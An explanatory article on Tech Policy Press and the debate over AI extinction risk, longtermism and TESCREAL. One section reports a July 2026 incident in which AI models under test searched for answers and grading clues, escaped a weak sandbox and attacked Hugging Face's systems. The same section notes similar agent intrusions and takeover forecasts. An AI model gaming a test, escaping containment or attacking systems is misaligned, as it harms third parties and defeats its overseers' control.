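# Tech Policy Press and Justin Hendrix on AI extinction risk and longtermism

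## What is Tech Policy Press, and what dispute does it write about?

Tech Policy Press is a US nonprofit publication about technology and democracy. Since 2023 it has run essays, interviews and news analysis on the dispute over how seriously to take the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity, and whether worrying about that draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Many of the contributors who write about the subject are hostile to talk of extinction, though some are not.

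### The publication

Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded the organization in Texas as Protego Press, which is still its legal name. Jones, who chairs the board, began his career as a corporate lawyer, according to the Strauss Center at the University of Texas. Intellispect's *Protego Press*, a profile drawn from tax filings, dates the founding to 2019, while Digital Content Next's *Justin Hendrix*, a speaker's biography, says he co-founded Tech Policy Press in 2020.

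In 2023, Tech Policy Press had three employees, took in about $500,000, all of it from contributions, and published more than 500 articles and podcasts. The pieces discussed below are a selection from its archive, chosen because they bear on extinction risk.

Tech Policy Press says on its website that it aims to advance "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy". It lists six areas of concern: concentration of power, technology and the economy, the ethics of technology, geopolitics, racism and other oppression, and elections. Catastrophic risk is not a separate area, but an article asking who gains from talk of extinction would fit easily under concentration of power.

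Besides reporting, Tech Policy Press publishes two main kinds of article. Its *Contributor Guidelines* describe "Analysis" as evidence-based context on a policy debate and "Perspective" as commentary with a clear opinion. Outside contributors submit finished drafts, usually of 800 to 1,500 words, and receive no pay. Tech Policy Press also releases a podcast, formerly called *The Sunday Show*, at least weekly and a newsletter every Sunday.

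Hendrix worked at *The Economist* for over a decade, including as vice president for business development and innovation, and then ran NYC Media Lab before starting Tech Policy Press. He teaches at NYU's engineering school and at Cornell Tech, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Justin Hendrix*, and sits on the board of editors of Just Security, a law and policy site.

Foundations and readers provide most of the money. Tech Policy Press sells no business sponsorship, and its public filings list donors above $5,000. Its website discloses these funders:

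| Year | Disclosed support |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Omidyar Network (research on encrypted messaging apps); Knight Foundation; Emerson Collective (a fellowship for Hendrix) |
| 2023 | Reset.tech |
| 2024 | Reset.tech; MacArthur Foundation; Knight Foundation; Ford Foundation; Silicon Valley Community Foundation; DuckDuckGo (a charitable donation) |
| 2025 | Reset.tech; MacArthur Foundation; Knight Foundation; Ford Foundation; Omidyar Network; DuckDuckGo (a charitable donation) |

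The list includes none of the leading AI developers. It gives no amounts, but Ford Foundation's *General Support* records a $150,000 grant, approved in July 2024 and running to August 2026. Spread over two years, the grant comes to $75,000 a year, about 15% of the publication's 2023 income. The editors say that they keep "full authority" over content and do not judge articles by donor support, but that they sometimes publish people whose organizations share a funder with them. Contributors must disclose relevant conflicts of interest.

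### Whose opinions are they?

Tech Policy Press says the views it publishes belong to their authors and "do not necessarily reflect" those of the publication, its board or its masthead.

Two essays from the autumn of 2026 show why this matters. In September, Barrett (2026) told readers in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* to treat the apocalyptic talk of AI executives as "a misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves. Three weeks later, in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) said the main danger was the unsolved alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. They wanted the law to cover the laboratories' own research and testing. The essays do not flatly contradict each other, since Barrett also wants Congress to act. But a reader who took Barrett's suspicion as the position of Tech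 Policy Press would have trouble explaining why it also published MacCarthy and Beier.

So no single signed essay can support the claim that "Tech Policy Press argues that extinction risk is a distraction." Its mission statement, its list of concerns and its choice of what to publish can be attributed to the organization. That choice is weak evidence of what the editors think, because although they receive far more drafts than they can use, they attribute many rejections to workload and scheduling. Hendrix is a special case because he both edits and writes. His 2023 news report on the AI pause letter carried a note that the views in it were his own.

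### The terms

Existential risk, or x-risk, usually means the risk of human extinction. Philosophers also use a wider definition that includes any permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count under that definition, even if everyone survived.

Much of the worry about AI concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. The fear is that people would lose control of such a system. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "we could lose control of the future to AI." Hendrix (2026) reported in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* that Altman was concerned AI would move too fast for people to follow what was happening.

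Present harms are the damage that AI systems already cause through fraud, biased decisions, surveillance, disinformation and exploited labor. For example, a criminal might use AI to imitate a grandson's voice on the phone and trick the grandmother into sending money.

Some recent events fall under both headings. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, also counted intrusions by agents of Anthropic and Meta. The intrusions were real cyberattacks on companies, so they were present harms. They also involved software acting outside its makers' control, which is what people worried about the future had been describing. The two kinds of danger were easier to keep apart in 2023, when the quarrel began.

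Two terms come up often in this dispute. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and it is a large funder of AI safety work. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because so many people could live in it. The two overlap, but many effective altruists spend their money on helping poor people or animals alive today. People can also fear extinction without being longtermists, since it would kill everyone now living. Some critics nonetheless group both with other ideas under the acronym TESCREAL.

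There are also two research communities. AI safety is associated with catastrophic and future risks, and AI ethics with present harms and the power behind them. The two communities overlap. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported a joint statement against AI harms whose signatories included Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known AI ethics researchers, and staff of Google DeepMind. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, shared the statement and cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention".

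### Spring 2023

OpenAI launched GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on March 14, 2023. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) drew wide attention. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

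The letter never uses the word "extinction". Its best-known passage is a series of questions about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and loss of control of civilization. The signatories also asked for new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated material and liability for harm. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the requested pause did not cover AI research in general or products already on sale.

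Hendrix covered the letter on March 29 in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (2023). By then it had more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Some of the signatures were fake, and the institute had to remove one in Altman's name. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Hendrix that he liked the idea of a pause. But he wanted one that also covered systems already in use and acknowledged the harm they were doing, and he did not think the letter proposed that.

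The sharpest reply came from Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", the letter had cited. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traced the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and urged regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In a passage quoted in *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023), they called longtermism, the philosophy they saw behind the letter, "a dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms. Mitchell said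 in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have."

On May 8, sixteen women and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South, complained in an open letter to the news media and policymakers that coverage of technology's dangers had for too long been "defined by tech CEOs and their public relations departments". Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) announced the letter.

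Three weeks later the chief executives of the leading AI companies put their names to a warning of their own. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on May 30, is a single sentence of 22 words. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to name pandemics and nuclear war as risks of comparable scale. More than 350 people had signed when Goudarzi (2023) reported it that day. They included:

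- Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize
- Russell and Peter Norvig, authors of the standard AI textbook
- people from outside the field, such as Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

No leader of Meta signed. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Musk and Wozniak didn't sign either. Altman had criticized the March letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

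Critics could point to a difference between the two texts. The March signatories had asked companies to stop doing something, while the May signatories, who included company heads, made no specific request. Meyer thought the missing detail was part of the attraction, because the sentence made the technology sound powerful without limiting what its makers could do next. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that longer statements bury the main point and that people object to small details. Both could be right, since Hendrycks was explaining why he wrote so little and Meyer why executives were willing to sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harm that people were already feeling.

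### Three claims

Critics of extinction talk often combine three claims: that AI is unlikely to cause extinction, that discussing the possibility distracts from present harms, and that discussing it serves AI companies. In Hendrix's March 2023 report, these claims come from different people. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected on grounds of plausibility, complaining that the letter's hypotheticals were not grounded in the reality of existing models. Bender described most of the letter's questions as hype that helps the people building AI "sell it". Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, thought the letter would make existing harms harder to tackle and suspected that it would benefit the companies it was meant to regulate. Neither of Narayanan's claims depends on how likely extinction is.

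Each of the three can be true without the others. Even if the danger is real, a legislature with time for only one AI bill might use it to address a remote catastrophe and leave telephone fraud alone. If the danger is negligible, talk of extinction would be mistaken, but the public alarm could still be useful by bringing new attention to AI in general and helping a fraud law pass.

Whether a claim serves a company's interests is also separate from whether it is true. A firm that makes storm shutters profits from hurricane warnings, but its profit has no bearing on whether the hurricane comes. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, took a position of this kind in September 2026, after Amodei had called for slower development. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his remarks at length. Sacks supported companies that slow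 down because their unreleased models frighten them, but told them to stop presenting the decision as altruism. He said that they faced heavy liability if a product caused a damaging cyberattack, that customers wanted reliable models, and that slowing down was "simply good business". "It serves the companies" can therefore mean different things, since Sacks was describing a commercial reason for caution and Bender had described one for hype.

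Each claim also needs different evidence. The likelihood of extinction depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them. To show that talk of extinction is a distraction, a critic needs evidence that it takes attention, money and legislative time that would otherwise have gone to present harms. To show that companies benefit, a critic has to point to investment, prestige or weaker rules that resulted from the talk. Showing that companies planned this also requires evidence of motive. An executive who profits from a warning can still sincerely believe it, and the warning can still be wrong.

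## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms and serve AI companies?

A week after the extinction statement appeared, Tech Policy Press published Burrell's (2023) *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, which argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and serves AI companies. Burrell saw the statement as the latest example of an old habit among technologists.

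### The future as a diversion

Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society, takes the idea from a 2010 book by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell. They studied "ubiquitous computing", the plan to put sensors and tiny computers everywhere, and noticed that its promoters always talked about a "proximate future" that was about to arrive. They argued that such talk distracts people from the present and excuses technologists from responsibility for it.

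Burrell thinks an extinction warning works the same way, even though it describes a dark future. It creates urgency, and nobody can disprove something that has not happened yet. It could also draw attention away from biased facial recognition, privacy violations and the exploitation of the workers who help build AI. Her main example is Sam Altman, who signed the statement soon after suggesting that European regulation might force OpenAI to leave. Burrell wrote that the timing was "perhaps not a coincidence". The proposed EU law dealt with present concerns such as copyright, privacy and police use of AI.

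The Altman example is weaker than it looks. On May 26, 2023, four days before the statement came out, he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave Europe. His behavior could mean that he would rather discuss a remote danger than obey a rule that would soon apply to him, but it could also mean that he fears extinction and dislikes that particular law.

Burrell is right that nobody could test the statement, because it gives no date or probability. But her essay shows that some predictions about AI can be proved wrong. She cites Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that self-driving cars would soon replace human drivers. It is also a poor reason to ignore a danger that no one can disprove it, since the same is true of a future nuclear war.

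By 2025 the complaint covered promises about AI as well as threats. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Eryk Salvaggio (2025), then a fellow at Tech Policy Press, argued that governments were making policy as if AGI were near because companies whose funding depends on that promise had told them so. He barely touched on extinction and worried more about AGI as a goal. He described experts who accept rising energy use in the hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis, and noted that labor unions have little say in a project meant to transform labor. He also pointed out that the goal keeps changing. Dario Amodei has described AGI as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has proposed a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

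Salvaggio bases the claim about researchers on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of its 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The number who answered may be well below 475, because respondents could skip whole topics, and only 36% chose to answer the questions in another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*.

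The question was also about method rather than timing, the subject of Salvaggio's title, so a researcher who expected someone to invent a better method within a year would have answered "unlikely" too.

AI progress has since made the survey out of date. Its panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning among the weaknesses the panel found. But in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents carried out many steps that nobody had asked for. That same month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected forecasts whose dates had moved much closer, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view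 that AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also found many skeptics, and a new survey might still find that most academics are doubtful. But the 2025 result is no longer a good reason for a legislature to wait, though Salvaggio's complaint about definitions holds up better.

### Misdirection, or an unsolved problem?

The July attack began when OpenAI tested its models on a set of cybersecurity challenges. Instead of solving them directly, the models looked online for answers and for clues about how they were being graded. A sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, was supposed to keep them off the open internet, but MacCarthy and Beier say the controls were too weak, nobody was monitoring the models, and the models had all the time and computing power they needed to keep trying. The models eventually got out and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Other badly designed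 experiments led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. According to a report that MacCarthy and Beier cite, companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong.

After this attack, it is hard to call loss of control purely speculative, because no criminal had told the models to attack anyone. The step from there to extinction is still speculative, since the models were trying to pass a test and better controls might have contained them. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack, nonetheless wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is an expert's impression, and the attack gives no way to measure how close a takeover is. Nor is the attack evidence of whether companies profit from the fear of extinction, or whether that fear leads lawmakers to neglect biased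 hiring software.

Mark MacCarthy and David Beier consider alignment an unsolved technical problem even for simple programs, and they expect that a sufficiently powerful model that tried to escape could get out of the best sandbox anyone can now build. The models in the July attack had not been released, so rules that take effect when a product goes on sale would have come too late. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientifically based protocols for AI research itself.

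MacCarthy and Beier take the technical problem behind extinction warnings very seriously, but they also accept a version of the distraction argument. In September, Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic, warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and within a week had appeared almost everywhere in the American media. MacCarthy and Beier call the coverage "a distracting media frenzy".

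Paul Barrett, writing three weeks earlier, begins with a congresswoman's meeting in suburban New Jersey, where his neighbors asked about data centers' heavy use of electricity and about self-improving machines taking over the world. He blames AI companies' chief executives for much of the confusion, because they describe a terrible danger and then talk as if someone else should prevent it.

Barrett offers two explanations for this. One, from the columnist Brian Merchant, is "doom marketing", in which executives exaggerate the power of their products to attract investors and customers. The other, from the computer scientist Cal Newport, is that the executives hold strange beliefs that they picked up from Silicon Valley's intellectual movements. The two do not fit together well, since Newport's explanation implies that the executives mean what they say. Barrett's main point holds under either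 explanation, because even a sincere warning can shift responsibility onto governments.

Barrett also accepts that extreme risks deserve precautions. "By all means, let's put safety first," he writes. He argues, as he and Justin Hendrix did in a 2023 report, that the way to do so is to set guardrails against dangers people already face. He wants small steps toward regulation now, partly to prepare for "drastic pull-the-plug options" if they become necessary.

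Barrett disagrees with MacCarthy and Beier about whether a company can act alone. He says that if Amodei believes AI is moving too fast, Amodei should slow down his own company and "just do it". MacCarthy and Beier describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, although all of them would be safer if everyone slowed down. A company that stops alone may lose its place for good while the danger arrives anyway. On that view, only a rule that binds every company would work.

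### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

The best direct test of the distraction argument is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

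Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the wording would be similar across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large the impact would be.

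The table gives the change that the extinction headlines produced compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
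| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.*

If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows would show falls, but only one figure does. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question again in the larger third experiment and found no effect. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

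Some people worried about extinction thought this settled the question. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Emma Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

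Her caution is right, because the critics' main worry is about institutions. A legislature has limited time and may have to choose between extinction and bias, but a participant in an experiment can give both high ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from years of lobbying and news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people talk about AI, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but don't settle the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

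Talk of extinction does not seem to have stopped US policymakers from addressing other AI harms in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as safety, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

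AI ethics groups also continued to receive funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to DAIR, the institute that Timnit Gebru founded. On November 1, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and organizations mostly held steady or rose after the spring, although one rough statistical model linked interest in extinction with less interest in copyright.

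Britain's AI Safety Summit that November is a better example for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organizers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. This division of labor is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but the summit still devoted most of the ministers' limited attention to future dangers.

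None of this shows what would have happened without the extinction debate. ChatGPT had made all AI topics more popular, so attention to present harms could have grown, but by less than it would have without that debate. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, so any effect on funding might have come later. The evidence from 2023 rules out a collapse in attention or funding for present harms, but not a smaller loss.

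Talk of extinction may also have competed poorly for attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reported that campaigns built on existential risk had not mobilized the public in a lasting way, and that people became more concerned when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Do the companies gain?

For years, many of the industry's richest executives dismissed fears about AI, which would be surprising if talk of extinction helped the whole industry. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos called it "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company has gained enormously from the AI boom, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Their companies attracted plenty of investment without warning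 of extinction.

A narrower claim may still hold, that talk of extinction serves companies whose main product is the promise of AGI. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By November 2023, when OpenAI was far richer, he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," though in 2026 he was issuing warnings again. A critic could say that he used the fear to raise money and had dropped it by 2023 because it had become awkward. But he had little reason to drop it if fear reliably sold AI, and his views may have changed.

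Lobbying is better evidence of what companies want than speeches are, because lobbying costs them money. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules for the most powerful models. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If the companies had wanted to use fear of catastrophe to write their own rules, such a bill would have been useful to them. Their opposition better fits Barrett's version of the charge, that executives talk about danger while resisting limits on what they do. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, companies insisted in 2023 that they were worried about safety and "pro-regulation", but the industry has since come to treat regulation as an obstacle.

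Companies asking for lighter rules have mostly talked about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the industry used the idea of a race with China to seek less regulation, closer military partnerships and other favors. In July 2026 Huang published a letter, signed by more than 100 companies including Google and Microsoft, that urged Washington not to restrict AI models that anyone can download. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) notes that the letter invoked American leadership and that Anthropic did not sign. Barrett criticizes both the China argument and the doom argument in the same essay, and the record supports his criticism of the China argument more strongly.

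By the autumn of 2026 the five most vocal AI developers, including Meta, were all calling for regulation. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the companies' statements for Tech Policy Press in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules". A company can get credit for such a call without giving up much. But if the warnings were meant to keep the public from pressing for regulation, they failed. Austin (2026) cites a poll in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data center construction until safeguards were in place.

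Anthropic then did, on a small scale, what Barrett had demanded. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wanted time to improve alignment and the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and other safety projects.

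Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who want a much longer slowdown, looked instead at how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed. Both views can be right, since a company could lose a good part of its lead by waiting six weeks and still do very little for the rest of the world, which is roughly what one would expect from MacCarthy and Beier's prisoner's dilemma.

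Eli Lifland had more hope for another of Amodei's promises. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), who wants the race stopped altogether, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer nearly left him speechless.

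It is harder to say whether the delay was good business. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, less than two weeks after the company went public. One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not panic. A LessWrong reader replying to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have turned to other work anyway.

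The laws Amodei proposed are harder to explain as self-interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", which suits a company that sells AI. But he also wants mandatory outside testing, government power to block the training or release of dangerous models, and freedom for states to pass stricter rules in most areas. Strict rules can favor a company that already follows them, but these would still bind Anthropic. A company that talked about extinction only to avoid oversight would have no reason to ask for them.

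## What do its writers and guests say about longtermism, effective altruism and TESCREAL?

Barrett relayed one explanation for AI executives' warnings, which was that the executives hold strange beliefs picked up from Silicon Valley's intellectual movements. The philosopher Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru have developed a similar idea into a full theory. They call the movements TESCREAL and argue that these beliefs drive the race to build AGI.

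Torres explained the theory on the Tech Policy Press podcast in May 2024. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) also interviewed Jenna Burrell, her Data & Society colleague Jacob Metcalf, and Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA. All four had contributed to *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Burrell and Metcalf edited the issue, gathering papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative, or too quick to generalize about people. He thought the reviewers were wrong, but critics of TESCREAL also complain that it generalizes about people too quickly.

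### Seven ideas in one word

Torres coined the acronym. The definitions below come from Ozy Brennan's essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, which attacks the concept but explains its parts clearly.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely or gain new senses |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create, or become, many new kinds of "posthuman" minds |
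| Singularitarianism | Humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | A community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve people's reasoning and decisions |
| Effective altruism | A community that uses reason and evidence to improve the world as much as possible |
| Longtermism | The effects of our actions on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

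Gebru and Torres link the seven TESCREAL ideologies through eugenics, the project of breeding "better" people. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they drew on texts by leaders of the movement to build AGI, reporting about who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They argue that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and that a second wave of eugenics began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. The other ideologies have close ties to transhumanism, and many people, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, fit several of the labels. Gebru and Torres also see the earlier eugenicists' prejudices and obsession with IQ in the AGI movement today.

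One founding text partly supports them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that introduced the term, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures among the ways humanity might lose its future. He imagined intellectually gifted people having fewer children until the species became "less brainy but more fertile". He set the worry aside because IQ scores were rising and evolution is slow. But in the same paper, he feared AI for a reason unrelated to breeding. He thought programmers might give a superintelligence the wrong goal, and that it might be clever enough to pursue that goal at everyone's expense.

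An idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. Someone with repugnant views about IQ could still be right that engineers cannot control a very capable AI, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better evidence on that question than the idea's history. The history is more relevant to whose interests the field serves. *Whose Safety?* (2026) addresses that subject, building on the TESCREAL thesis to argue that the promised future leaves out Black people.

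Brennan grants that the label is useful to outsiders. A newcomer to Silicon Valley may notice shared assumptions that the locals no longer see, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Torres often writes as if anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts them all, and many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. A legislator deciding whether to slow AI down would learn little from the label, because Torres and Gebru apply it both to Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths.

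### Did ideas or money build the AI companies?

Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains nearly everything about most companies, but is "only half of the picture" or less for the leading AI companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had long been part of the TESCREAL movement when they co-founded DeepMind. Torres says they founded it because they believed superintelligence would bring either utopia or ruin. Google bought the company in 2014, hoping to make money from it. Torres gives a similar account of OpenAI and Anthropic, and adds that Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people predicting AI doom, helped DeepMind find funding and inspired Altman.

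People worried about extinction accept some of this. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer, an outlet focused on AI safety, also credits the "doomer" canon with inspiring Altman to found OpenAI.

Belief may explain why a few people set out to build AGI early on, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon then put in billions because, as Torres acknowledges, they expected to make billions. Torres's claim that AGI would almost certainly not be a topic today without these ideologies is harder to accept. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, dates the movement to the early 1990s, with older roots in eugenics and Russian Cosmism. But Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning about "the dominance of the machine" in 1960, so the fear, at least, is thirty years older than the movement.

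Torres concedes that many people at these companies reject the TESCREAL vision or don't know how close they are to it, and has contacts at DeepMind who criticize it. This doesn't contradict the claim about the founders, but it means ideology explains less well what thousands of employees are doing now.

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, combines the two explanations. In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview published that April, he called the technology billionaires "true believers" whose ideology persuades them that whatever enriches them also helps humanity. He said this ideology gives them "moral absolution". His account is more plausible than pure greed or pure faith, but very hard to disprove, because every profitable decision seems to confirm it.

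*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) covers 14 texts from the industry's leaders, ten of which combine a nearly utopian future with the belief that technology is the main driver of progress. These texts don't help much in judging whether the executives are sincere, because someone selling the technology would write the same things as someone who believed in it.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe?

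Metcalf told Hendrix that ordinary people think of *The Terminator* when they hear "existential risk", but that for TESCREALists "existential risk is humans continuing to exist." Torres made the point more carefully, arguing that longtermists count our descendants, including engineered posthumans, as part of "humanity", so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without "human extinction" having occurred. On Torres's account, longtermists would also conclude that an existential catastrophe had probably happened if humanity never re-engineered itself.

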